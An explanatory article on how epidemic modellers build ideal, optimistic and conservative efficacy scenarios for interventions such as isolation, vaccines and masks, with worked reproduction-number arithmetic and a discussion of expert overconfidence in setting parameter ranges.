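# Ideal, optimistic and conservative scenarios for intervention efficacy in epidemic models

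## What an efficacy scenario is, and the epidemic arithmetic behind it

An efficacy scenario is an epidemic projection in which the modeller assumes how well an intervention, such as a vaccine or isolation programme, will work. Modellers usually produce several scenarios and compare the projected case counts. They keep the disease, the population and the starting number of infections the same, and change only the assumed efficacy.

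Modellers use efficacy scenarios because officials have to order vaccine or open isolation wards while an outbreak is still small, and most of the evidence on how well those measures work arrives after it has grown. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, June 2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), assumed four levels of patient isolation for an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Newsday reported that the actual level was unknown. A single best guess would have hidden how much the projections depended on the quantity most in doubt.

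### From reproduction numbers to population effectiveness

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody intervenes. With an R0 of 2.5, ten cases infect 25 people, who infect about 62 more. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, warn against treating R0 as a fixed property of the pathogen, because it depends on how often people meet as well as on biology. One review they cite found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. They also point out that vaccination does not lower R0, which by definition describes a fully susceptible population. Vaccination lowers the effective reproduction number, Re, which is the average number of people one case infects under actual conditions, including interventions and immunity.

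Neither number measures how fast an epidemic grows. A modeller also needs the generation interval, the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, put the doubling time of a growing outbreak at roughly ln(2) × Tg / (R0 - 1), where Tg is the generation interval. At an R0 of 2.5, cases double in about a week if the generation interval is 15 days. If it is three days, they double in less than a day and a half, so a programme that takes a fortnight to set up starts very late in the outbreak.

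How well an intervention works depends mainly on its efficacy and its reach. Efficacy is the reduction in risk or transmission among people who receive the intervention as intended. Reach is the share of the relevant people who receive it in time. Isolation that stops all onward transmission from a patient has an efficacy of 100%, but it does little to control an outbreak if only one patient in five is isolated. CDC's *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* has separate entries for the probability of identifying a patient, the delay before isolation and the reduction in infectiousness afterwards.

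For the arithmetic of an epidemic, a modeller can combine efficacy, reach, adherence and delay into one number: population effectiveness, E, the proportional cut in transmission across the whole population. Then

Re = R0(1 - E).

In the simplest case, E is efficacy times reach. Suppose a hypothetical disease has an R0 of 2.5, and an intervention with 80% efficacy reaches half the people it should. Then E is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and Re is 2.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.5.

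The best choice of intervention can depend on the level of E that a programme can achieve. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* compares interventions across 37 Ebola models, with effectiveness ranging from 0% to 100%. At equal effectiveness, reducing transmission in the community generally led to fewer cases than reducing it at funerals. But if responders could achieve only a 20% reduction in the community and a 40% reduction at funerals, the funeral measure led to fewer cases.

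### The control threshold

An outbreak shrinks when each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. Putting the formula for Re into that condition gives the level of E that control requires:

R0(1 - E) < 1

1 - E < 1/R0

E > 1 - 1/R0.

For an R0 of 2.5, the threshold is 1 - 0.4, or 60%. It is 33% for an R0 of 1.5, 80% for an R0 of 5 and 92% for an R0 of 12. The same threshold applies if the intervention shortens the infectious period instead of making each contact less risky. *Structure of epidemic models* gives the equivalent condition that the removal rate must rise by a factor greater than R0. With an R0 of 2.5, the infectious period must therefore fall to less than 40% of its usual length, a cut of more than 60%.

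Values of E that seem similar can fall on opposite sides of this threshold. In the invented example, an E of 50% leaves Re at 1.25, so the outbreak keeps growing, but an E of 70% lowers Re to 0.75, so it dies away. The threshold is only as certain as the estimate of R0. If the true R0 is 3, the threshold is 67%, and a programme designed to deliver 65% falls short.

Averages can also mislead, a problem that Parag, Santillana and colleagues (2026) analyse in detail in *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability*. Suppose the invented disease is spreading in two districts with 100 cases each, and E is 80% in the first and 40% in the second. The average is 60%, exactly the threshold, so the overall Re is 1 and the total stays at 200 in the next generation. But the outbreak is not stable, because Re is 0.5 in the first district and 1.5 in the second. By the third generation, the first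 district has about 13 new cases and the second about 338, for a total of 350.

Officials also use "control" to mean things other than an Re below 1. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, also list no transmission in a defined area, which is a harder target, and severe cases staying below a limit the health service can bear. In the invented example, an intervention with an E of 50% doesn't bring Re below 1, but it might still keep severe cases below that limit, at least for a while.

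### Two kinds of model

In a compartmental model, people move between groups: susceptible, infectious and recovered in the simplest version, which modellers call SIR. With a population of N, two equations describe the flow:

dS/dt = -βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N - γI.

Here S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow if β is larger than γ, and R0 is β/γ. The epidemic eventually slows even without intervention, because fewer people remain susceptible. With fixed inputs, the equations give the same curve every time. To add an intervention with efficacy E, the modeller replaces β with (1 - E)β. Ramraj and Poornima (2026), in *SEIR+D epidemic modeling of infectious disease dynamics in Ebolowa*, use a version with extra compartments for latent infections and deaths.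 They compare a "moderate" 40% cut in transmission with a "strong" 70% cut. Their R0 is 3, so the threshold of 67% lies between the two. The strong cut also begins ten days earlier, however, so the difference between the curves reflects timing as well as efficacy.

A branching process is a simulated family tree of cases. The modeller starts with one case or a few, draws a random number of new infections for each, draws the times at which those infections occur, and repeats. The mean number of new infections per case is R0 without an intervention and R0(1 - E) with one. The variability also matters, because for many diseases a few people cause most of the infections. Modellers usually represent this with a negative binomial distribution, in which a small value of the parameter k means very uneven transmission. For an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.5, 41% of cases infect nobody, and an outbreak that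 starts from a single case has a 56% chance of dying out by chance alone. With a Poisson distribution, which is much less variable, those figures are 8% and 11%. The basic version ignores the fall in the number of susceptible people as the outbreak grows, so it suits the early stage, when immunity has little effect and chance matters most.

Random models also show that E alone doesn't determine how likely an outbreak is to die out. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* distinguishes an intervention that makes every case somewhat less infectious from one that stops some cases from transmitting at all and doesn't affect the rest. Both can have an E of 40%. With an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.5, an outbreak from one case dies out 77% of the time if the intervention makes every case 40% less infectious, and 86% of the time if it completely stops transmission from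 40% of cases. The average number of infections per case is the same, but completely stopping some cases makes it more likely that every chain of transmission ends early.

### Projections, forecasts and the spread of runs

A forecast describes what is expected to happen, with its uncertainty, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, add that projections usually include probabilities for the outcomes but not for the assumptions. For example, "If E is 40%, the chance of more than 10,000 cases is four in five" is a projection, and someone who thinks an E of 40% is very unlikely can still accept it.

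Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* that mechanistic epidemic models are notoriously poor at forecasting, because real conditions soon depart from the models' assumptions, but much better at answering "what if" questions.

Someone can turn scenario projections into a forecast by assigning each scenario a probability. Suppose the chance of passing 10,000 cases is 5% under one set of assumptions and 80% under another. Weighting the two sets at 70% and 30% gives a forecast of 27.5%, and reversing the weights gives 57.5%. Runge and colleagues consider this a legitimate use of scenarios, provided that the scenarios together cover the important uncertainties, but they found that none of the first 17 rounds of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub was designed for it. A reader who looks at several scenarios and picks the middle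 one is also weighting them, roughly and without justifying the weights.

Modellers do not all use the word "scenario" in the same way. In a workshop talk summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London reserved "projection" for an extrapolation of present conditions and "scenario" for one in which conditions change. Many efficacy scenarios would count as scenarios, not projections, under his definitions.

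Outcomes are also uncertain within each scenario, because a simulation run is one random realisation of the model. A scenario usually comprises hundreds of runs, often with different draws for quantities such as R0. Epiverse-TRACE's *Comparing public health outcomes of interventions*, a tutorial for outbreak analysts, includes an Ebola exercise with two scenarios, a 50% cut in transmission from day 60 and a 10% cut from day 30. Each scenario uses 100 values of the transmission rate with 100 runs per value, for 20,000 runs in all. The larger cut averts a median of 34 infections (interval 1 to 120), and the smaller cut averts a median of 23 (interval -17 to 124). The lower bound for the smaller cut is negative because some simulated outbreaks, by chance, grew larger with the intervention than without it.

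In an outbreak that small, chance variation between runs is much larger than the difference between the two policies. Modellers can reduce this noise by pairing runs, using the same random draws in every scenario as far as the model allows. They can also add runs until the distribution of results stabilises. Neither step reduces the uncertainty between scenarios, because runs that assume an E of 40% provide no evidence about whether E is 40%, however many there are.

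### Ideal, optimistic and conservative sets

A parameter set is one complete list of values given to a model for one scenario. The ideal set describes an intervention that works as designed and reaches nearly everyone. It gives an upper bound on the intervention's effect, which nobody should expect to reach in practice. Fraser and colleagues based their analysis on such an intervention, with no delay between symptoms and isolation. Isolation cannot prevent infections that patients cause before they have symptoms, so perfect isolation by itself controls an outbreak only if this early transmission makes up less than 1/R0 of the total, or 40% in the invented example. If the outbreak grows even under ideal values, better delivery alone cannot make the measure sufficient, and officials need another measure as well.

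The optimistic set contains values for good performance that a real programme could plausibly achieve. In the conservative set, the intervention has little effect, so case counts are high. Readers can interpret "conservative" in more than one way, however.

These labels are not standard. Mooring and colleagues grade isolation from "poor" to "extremely high", and other modellers use "pessimistic", "central" and "optimistic". The labels can also describe more than the intervention. In *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control*, the optimistic and pessimistic columns include properties of the disease, such as the share of carriers without symptoms (40% and 55%, respectively). *The potential impact of a “curative intervention” for HIV* uses "optimistic" for the background epidemic, against which it tests an "idealised" cure. The cure prevents very few infections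 in the optimistic case because few would occur without it.

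## Turning an intervention into model parameters

To calculate population effectiveness, E, a modeller has to decide which step of transmission the intervention acts on. In the SIR model, the transmission rate β is the product of c, the number of contacts a person has per day, and p, the probability that a contact between an infectious and a susceptible person passes on the infection. The average infectious period is 1/γ, so R0 = cp/γ.

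An intervention can reduce contacts, make susceptible people harder to infect, make infected people less infectious, or shorten the time they spend among others while infectious. The table gives the model term for each effect when everyone receives the intervention, where x is the proportional reduction.

| What changes | Example | Change in the model | Re |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rate | School closure | c becomes (1 - x)c | R0(1 - x) |
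| Susceptibility | Vaccine that prevents infection | Each person's infection rate becomes (1 - x)βI/N | R0(1 - x) |
| Infectiousness | Masks on infected people | Each infected person counts as 1 - x of a case | R0(1 - x) |
| Time spent infectious | Isolation or treatment | γ becomes γ + δ, where δ is the extra removal rate | R0 × γ/(γ + δ) |

Some measures fit more than one row, and others, such as air disinfection, simply lower p. Epiverse-TRACE's *Modelling intervention scenarios*, a guide to an epidemic software package, models a school closure as a 30% cut in the contacts of people under 20 and a mask mandate as a 10% cut in the transmission rate.

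The choice of row affects how fast the epidemic grows as well as Re. *Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics* (Favero, Scalia Tomba and Britton, 2022) shows that vaccination and uniform cuts in contacts or transmission leave the generation interval unchanged. Isolation, screening and contact tracing alter it, and in the paper's COVID-19 example they shorten it, because they prevent later infections but not early ones. If two measures each reduce Re to 1.5, cases double about every 21 days under one that leaves the generation interval at 15 days, and about every 14 days under one that shortens it to 10 days. The second measure therefore allows more cases by any given date, even with the same E.

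### Isolation

Isolation prevents only the infections that a patient would have caused afterwards. If it then stops transmission completely,

E = share of cases isolated × share of a case's infectiousness still to come.

Suppose health workers isolate 70% of cases in the invented outbreak, and on average 20% of a patient's infectiousness has passed by then. E is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. With an R0 of 2.5, Re is 1.1 and the outbreak keeps growing. A modeller who entered 70% for E would get an Re of 0.75 and project that the outbreak dies out.

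Favero and colleagues write the same relationship as a sum. They divide R0 into the infections a person causes before symptoms, R(1), and those the person causes afterwards, R(2). Isolation at the onset of symptoms reduces only the second part:

Re = R(1) + ρR(2),

where ρ is the share of later transmission that remains. In the invented example, R(1) is 0.5, R(2) is 2 and ρ is 0.3, which again gives 1.1. R(1) is therefore a floor for Re.

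For COVID-19, that lower limit on Re was high. *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* estimates that R0 was 2.19 without control measures and that 53% of infectiousness came before symptoms. On those figures, isolating every patient when symptoms began would have left Re at about 1.16, even if every infected person developed symptoms. Isolating 70% of patients would have left it at about 1.47.

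Delays also vary from patient to patient, so a single "share still to come" is a simplification. The general form, which *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* uses for diagnosis, is an integral:

Re = ∫ β(τ)F(τ) dτ.

Here β(τ) is the rate at which a person infects others τ days after their own infection, and F(τ) is the probability that they are still undiagnosed at that point. A faster programme makes F fall earlier, while β depends more on the disease.

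In its model of the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, CDC assumed an average of two days between the start of symptoms and isolation, and no transmission after isolation. Mooring and colleagues also assumed that nobody is infectious before symptoms, so little transmission happens before isolation. At the midpoint of CDC's range for the timing of infections, about 11% of transmission would happen during the delay. Isolating 70% of patients then gives an E of about 62%, and isolating 95% gives about 84%. The 70% scenario is just above the 60% threshold for an R0 of 2.5, and a slightly longer delay would put it below.

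### Three kinds of vaccine efficacy

A vaccine can prevent infection, prevent disease in people who become infected anyway, or make those people less likely to infect others. Efficacy against infection, VE_S, lowers the rate at which vaccinated people become infected. Efficacy against onward transmission, VE_I, lowers their infectiousness if they do. When a share v of the population has had the vaccine and people mix at random,

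Re = R0[1 - v + v(1 - VE_S)(1 - VE_I)].

This formula doesn't include protection against disease, which reduces the number of infections that become recognised cases, hospital admissions or deaths. Such protection slows the spread only if people without symptoms transmit less, in which case the modeller should count that effect in VE_I.

Confusing these quantities can reverse a projection. Suppose a trial finds 80% efficacy against disease. The vaccine might prevent 50% of infections and also prevent disease in 60% of vaccinated people who still get infected, since 1 - (0.5 × 0.4) = 80%. If 80% of the population in the invented example receives the vaccine, and it has no effect on onward transmission, E is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% and Re is 1.5. A modeller who entered the trial's 80% as efficacy against infection would get an E of 64% and an Re of 0.9. If the vaccine also cut onward transmission by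 30%, the true Re would be 1.2.

Studies often do not provide the figure a model needs. *Incorporating vaccine effects into epidemiological models* (Middleton, Eales and colleagues, 2026) notes that many measure symptomatic or medically attended illness, so they give limited information about protection against infection.

### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

A vaccine efficacy against infection of 50% can mean that every vaccinated person's risk per exposure falls by half, which modellers call leaky protection, or that half of vaccinated people are completely immune and the rest have no protection, which they call all-or-nothing protection. *An Infinite-Dimensional SIS Model* (2020) credits the two models to Smith, Rodrigues and Fine, and the names to Halloran and colleagues.

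To model a leaky vaccine with efficacy k, the modeller multiplies the infection rate of all vaccinated people by 1 - k. For an all-or-nothing vaccine, the modeller moves a share k of vaccinated people to the immune group and leaves the rest at the full infection rate. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (Lee, Nande and colleagues, 2025) covers both types and everything between them with two parameters. A share ε_A of vaccinated people get some protection, which lowers their risk per exposure by a fraction ε_L, so overall efficacy is ε_A × ε_L.

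The difference appears when people are exposed repeatedly. Suppose each exposure has a 20% chance of infecting an unprotected person, and the vaccine has 50% efficacy. The table shows the share of each group infected after a given number of exposures. The last column shows the efficacy that a study would calculate for the leaky vaccine by comparing those shares.

| Exposures | Unvaccinated | All-or-nothing | Leaky | Measured efficacy, leaky |
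|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 45% | 65% | 27% |
| 20 | 99% | 49% | 88% | 11% |

After one exposure, the two vaccines perform equally well. With repeated exposure, the leaky vaccine performs worse, because everyone who received it risks infection each time, while the half made immune by the all-or-nothing vaccine stay protected.

A whole epidemic works in the same way. *An Infinite-Dimensional SIS Model* proves that the two mechanisms have the same effect on the reproduction number, so the early curves look alike. The totals differ. For a leaky vaccine, *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model* gives the share of the population eventually infected, Z, as the solution of

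Z = (1 - v)(1 - e^(-R0 Z)) + v(1 - e^(-(1 - k)R0 Z)).

The equivalent for an all-or-nothing vaccine is

Z = (1 - kv)(1 - e^(-R0 Z)).

Suppose 80% of people in the invented example receive a vaccine with 50% efficacy before the outbreak starts. Re is 1.5 whether protection is leaky or all-or-nothing, but the epidemic eventually infects 54% of the population if it is leaky and 35% if it is all-or-nothing, compared with 89% without a vaccine. In a city of 100,000 people, the two readings of "50% efficacy" give projections that differ by about 19,000 infections.

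*Epidemic modelling* (2008) points out that, at equal efficacy, a major outbreak always ends up smaller with an all-or-nothing vaccine than with a leaky one. Lee and colleagues varied R0 from 1 to 3 and efficacy from 50% to 100%, along with the coverage and timing of vaccination. In about 35% of the combinations, the estimated reduction in epidemic size differed by at least five percentage points between the two assumptions, and the largest gap was about 30 points. The gap was widest when R0 was high, efficacy was near 50%, and many people were vaccinated before the epidemic had spread far. The choice of assumption matters little for a vaccine that is nearly perfect or that stops the outbreak early, because few people then face repeated exposure.

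Whether protection is assumed to be leaky or all-or-nothing can also change who should get the vaccine first. *Leaky protection reveals three patterns in the relative advantages of vaccination strategies* (2026) compares random vaccination with prioritizing the most exposed people. With leaky protection and an R0 of 7, stronger priority for highly exposed people lowered the peak of the epidemic but raised the total number infected. With all-or-nothing protection, it lowered the peak without raising the total. Leaky protection is less useful for highly exposed people if most of them will eventually be infected anyway.

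Trials rarely reveal the mechanism, because identifying it requires following people through repeated exposures of known intensity. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that models include uncertainty about it. In an efficacy scenario, that means running the model with each mechanism at the same nominal efficacy, since efficacy alone doesn't determine the result.

### Masks

A mask can act twice: it filters what an infected wearer breathes out and what a susceptible wearer breathes in. Let a be adoption, the share of people wearing masks, and let e be efficiency, the proportional cut in transmission from one mask. If the chance that a person wears a mask is the same at every encounter, the average reduction on each side is ae, and transmission scales as

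(1 - ae)².

With 80% adoption and 50% efficiency, R0 is multiplied by 0.6² = 0.36. An R0 of 2.5 falls to 0.9, so masks alone would control the hypothetical outbreak. Bhatia's *The Multiplicative Power of Masks* reports that transmission drops by up to 60% when 60% of people wear masks that are 60% effective, and the same formula accounts for this figure.

Kot (2020), in *Critical levels of mask efficiency and of mask adoption*, reached a less favourable result from the same inputs. In that model, which dates from June 2020, some people always wear masks and the others never do. If the two groups mix at random,

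Re = R0[1 - a + a(1 - e)²].

At 80% adoption, Re is exactly 1 when efficiency is 50%, so Kot gives 50% as the critical efficiency, whereas the squared formula gives about 46%. The figures differ because people who never wear masks are more likely both to catch the infection and to pass it on. They are 20% of the population but a third of the people infected, so infected people are less likely to wear masks than the public as a whole. Kot's assumption is the safer one for a mask mandate that a fixed minority ignores.

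Both formulas assume random mixing. *Bidirectional Impact of Imperfect Mask Use on Reproduction Number of COVID-19* (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020) reports Fisman and colleagues' finding that masks benefit the population less if wearers mix mainly with other wearers. The loss can be large. If half of each person's contacts in the invented example are with people who share their habit and the other half are random, Re is about 1.6, because the infection can persist among people without masks.

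Kot's e is also measured in the laboratory, as the fraction of particles that the mask blocks. The surgical masks in the model block 58% of the particles that penetrate most easily, and some fabrics block only about 10%. Converting filtration into a reduction in transmission requires an assumption about how the risk of infection depends on dose. For the main results, Kot assumes that the probability of infection is proportional to the number of particles inhaled. With an exponential dose-response curve instead, the critical efficiency in one example rose by about 12%, to roughly 56%.

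### Combining measures

Two measures that cut transmission by 30% and 40% don't cut it by 70%. The second can act only on the transmission that the first has left, so 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% remains and E is 58%. For any number of independent measures,

E = 1 - (1 - E1)(1 - E2)(1 - E3)...

In the invented example, multiplying gives an Re of 1.05 and adding gives 0.75, so adding would make a slowly growing outbreak appear to be dying out.

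The effects of two measures are not independent when the same people refuse both. Favero and colleagues account for this by letting adherence vary between individuals. The factor that multiplies R0 is the average of the product of the two reductions, which equals the product of the averages only if the reductions are uncorrelated.

Suppose both measures limit what infected people pass on, and half the population follows each. One reduces a follower's transmission by 60% and the other by 80%, which gives the population averages of 30% and 40%. If adherence to one is independent of adherence to the other, E is 58%. If the same half follows both, their transmission falls to 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of normal, while everyone else's stays at 100%. The average is 54%, so E is 46% and Re is 1.35. Adding the two population averages would be correct only if each half followed a different measure, which is hard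 to imagine.

Measures can also overlap in time. Symptoms, screening and contact tracing can each lead to isolation, but a patient enters isolation only once. Favero and colleagues therefore calculate the combined effect from the earliest of the three detection times. Multiplying a separate E for each route would count some prevented infections twice. Masks and isolation are easier to combine because masks reduce transmission by the same proportion before and after symptoms.

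The rule applies to transmission, not to the number of cases. Epiverse-TRACE simulated temporary closures in a UK-like population with an R0 of 1.3 over 600 days. The simulation produced about 21.8 million infections with schools closed, about 22.8 million with workplaces closed, and 6.8 million with both closed. Part of this reduction was only a delay, because the simulation stopped before the postponed epidemics had ended. When R0 was 1.6, some combinations led to more total infections than single measures, because they left more people susceptible when the restrictions ended and the epidemic that followed was larger.

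### From trial efficacy to field effect

Trial efficacy usually overstates an intervention's effect in a population because it leaves out limited reach, poor adherence and delay. A vaccine with 80% efficacy against infection, given to half the population, has an E of 40% at best, and 36% if a tenth of recipients get it too late.

Efficacy can also look lower in the field even when delivery is perfect. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, explains that a fixed reduction in risk per exposure prevents a smaller share of infections among people with many exposures. In the earlier table, the same biological protection would give a measured efficacy of 50% in a trial whose participants were exposed once and 27% in a programme whose participants were exposed ten times.

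That does not justify automatically discounting every trial result. Middleton and colleagues show that a common way of using vaccine studies makes a leaky vaccine look less effective than it is. Most studies compare the total share infected in each group, so repeated exposure has already lowered the efficacy they report. If a modeller enters that figure as the reduction in infection risk per exposure, repeated exposure in the simulation lowers it again.

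In one of their examples, R0 is 2.6, coverage is 60% and measured efficacy is 30%. If the modeller enters 30% directly, the model projects that 82% of the population becomes infected. A per-exposure reduction of 51% reproduces the measured 30%, and entering 51% instead lowers the projection to 68%. The correction works best when the modeller knows the R0 and coverage where the study took place. It can make the projection less accurate if the modeller assumes the wrong mechanism, because a total-based figure is already the right input for an all-or-nothing vaccine. For a leaky vaccine, Middleton and colleagues prefer a hazard-based estimate, which compares the risk at each moment among people who are still uninfected.

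Isolation performed poorly in the field during the West African Ebola epidemic, compared with perfect isolation rather than a trial result. *Modeling the effect of comprehensive interventions on Ebola virus transmission* estimates that isolated patients remained 43% as infectious as other patients in Guinea, 42% in Sierra Leone and 56% in Liberia. In the model they also stayed infectious for longer, which offset part of the benefit. If we use Guinea's figure and ignore the extra time, isolating 70% of cases in the invented outbreak after 20% of their infectiousness has passed gives an E of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.57, or about 32%. Re is then 1.7, compared with 1.1 if isolation stops all further transmission.

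## Choosing the ideal, optimistic and conservative values

Modellers rarely know in advance whether isolation in a new programme will work almost perfectly or as poorly as it did in West Africa, so they have to choose a range of efficacy values. Some ranges are supported by much better evidence than others.

### Sources of a range, from strongest to weakest

A randomised trial is the best source for these values, because its confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested appliances that disinfect air with ultraviolet light in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes. Each home had two matched zones, where the appliances were alternately on and off over 110 weeks. Residents had 248 respiratory infections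 with the appliances off and 227 with them on. The rate ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with anything from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase. A modeller could use 23% as the optimistic value and zero as the conservative one, since the appliances are unlikely to cause infections.

The appliances may have worked even though the interval includes zero. Shoubridge and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it could easily miss a 10% reduction. A time-series analysis they added later found 12.2% fewer infections per week, well inside the original interval. Pooling several trials would narrow the range. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) and *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) are protocols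 for two more trials in care homes. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance, so someone who applies a care-home result to schools needs a wider range than the trial's interval.

Field studies without randomisation come next. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) studied 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents. Ten homes were allocated to usual care, one to lamps in common rooms, and one to lamps in both common rooms and residents' rooms. With only one home in each treated group, a difference in infections could be due to the home rather than the lamps. One listed affiliation is a company, UV Medico. A study like this can suggest a value to test, but its statistical interval understates the real uncertainty.

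Data from past programmes reflect the late starts, refusals and overworked staff that trials tend to leave out. In the West African Ebola epidemic, isolation cut patients' infectiousness by an estimated 44% to 58%. A modeller planning for a similar outbreak could start with that range, although it comes from a fitted model and covers only three countries. Sometimes the closest available data are for a different disease, as with Ervebo, an Ebola vaccine whose efficacy against Bundibugyo virus was unknown when the 2026 outbreak began.

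When no past programme is similar enough, the modeller can ask experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a formal procedure called the classical model. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the unknown quantity and for calibration questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. An expert with sound 90% ranges should miss about one answer in ten. By chance, such an expert would miss three or more out of ten 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. The analysts use the probability of missing at least that many by chance as an accuracy score, multiply it by a score for how informative the ranges are, and weight the experts by the result. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

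The 5th and 95th percentiles of the experts' combined judgement can serve as the conservative and optimistic values. But Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. Experts may therefore be better at estimating how much transmission a ward prevents than how many patients will agree to enter it.

An engineering limit is the most that a measure could do, so it can supply an ideal value but not an optimistic or conservative one. If the invented programme has 100 isolation beds and each patient stays ten days, it can admit ten patients a day. At 20 new cases a day, it can isolate at most half of them. For air cleaning, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities (2023), an advocacy group and a research organisation, put the upper limit at six air changes an hour for mechanical ventilation, the equivalent of 12 for filtration, and the equivalent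 of 24 to 100 for ultraviolet lamps aimed at the upper part of a room. In a well-mixed room, the steady level of airborne virus is inversely proportional to the rate of removal, so going from two changes an hour to 24 cuts it by 92%. Transmission across a population will fall by less, because people also infect each other at close range, by touch and in untreated rooms.

Round numbers are the weakest source of these values because no evidence supports their size. Brouwer and colleagues fitted a model to COVID-19 data from Michigan up to 5 April 2021 and projected the next four weeks with transmission unchanged, 25% higher and 25% lower. The median projections were 14,200, 21,900 and 7,400 reported cases, respectively. This is a reasonable way to show how sensitive a projection is to transmission, and they suggest preparing such scenarios routinely because transmission changes. However, the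 cases that Michigan eventually reported fitted a 45% cut, so 25% was not the limit of what was plausible. Calling the 25% cut "optimistic" would have wrongly implied that someone had assessed what was achievable.

Most parameter sets draw on several of these sources. The modeller might take the effect of isolation from a past programme, ask an expert to estimate the share of patients isolated, and guess the delay, so they should record the source beside each value.

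### Why expert ranges are usually too narrow

People who set ranges by judgement tend to be overconfident. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report that ranges people are 90% confident in typically contain the true value about half the time. They found information technology professionals and students about equally overconfident.

Epidemic specialists make the same error. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) describes an April 2020 survey that asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians four questions about the pandemic's toll by the end of the year. For each question, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. On average, three of each expert's four ranges should have contained the outcome,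 but only 1.8 did. The median expert expected 30,000 deaths in the UK, while the official count was 75,346, and members of the public did worse than the experts.

The COVID-19 experts guessed too low, but published predictions for the 2014 Ebola epidemic were often too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which four of seven "best case" predictions still exceeded the eventual death toll. Shifting every expert range upwards would therefore have made the Ebola predictions worse. A modeller who cannot tell in advance which way the experts will err has to widen the range on both sides.

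Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, asked Ebola specialists for monthly predictions during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. About half of the specialists were interviewed in the affected area or had just returned from it. Each expert distributed 20 chips across possible case counts, with each chip worth 5% of probability. For January 2020, the experts gave no probability to 20 or more cases in the health zone of Beni, which then reported 22. The interviewer had briefly discussed overconfidence with them beforehand. The chip format may have contributed to the zero estimate, because an expert who thought the chance was 2% had to enter either zero or 5%.

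Asking for ranges in a better format reduces experts' overconfidence somewhat. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked epidemiologists and ecologists for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess. The experts then stated how confident they were that the range contained the truth. Ranges with a nominal confidence of 80% contained it 68% of the time, which is still too low but much better than in earlier studies.

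Training alone may not make individual experts statistically accurate. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study in three African countries, experts received training before the interviews, but none was statistically accurate individually. Weighted combinations of their answers were accurate in all three countries. Across 33 applications of the classical model, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate, and that weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally.

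Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed across 40 panels, so agreement is not a good reason to narrow a range. How analysts combine the answers matters more. In 49 panels, averaging the experts' best guesses gave a mean error of about 1,470 times the true value, because a few very large errors dominated the mean. Combining the experts' full distributions and taking the median reduced the mean error to 3.8 times the true value with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights. A modeller should therefore ask every adviser for a range, even if the scenario will use only one number from it.

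Hit rates like these can also be used to make a rough correction to a range. Suppose an adviser is 90% sure that the invented programme will isolate between 50% and 70% of cases, but such ranges contain the truth only half the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range must be 2.4 times as wide, or about 36% to 84%, to contain the truth 90% of the time. An 80% range with the hit rate that Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues found would need to be only about 1.3 times as wide. This correction assumes that the centre of the range is right, which it may not be.

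### Three sets for case isolation

For the invented outbreak, population effectiveness is

E = share of cases isolated × share of transmission prevented per isolated case.

The second factor covers infections patients cause before isolation and any they cause during it. The table gives the three sets, with R0 at 2.5.

| Set | Share isolated | Transmission prevented per isolated case | E | Re |
|---|---|---|---|---|
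| Ideal | 90% | 80% | 72% | 0.70 |
| Optimistic | 70% | 70% | 49% | 1.28 |
| Conservative | 50% | 60% | 30% | 1.75 |

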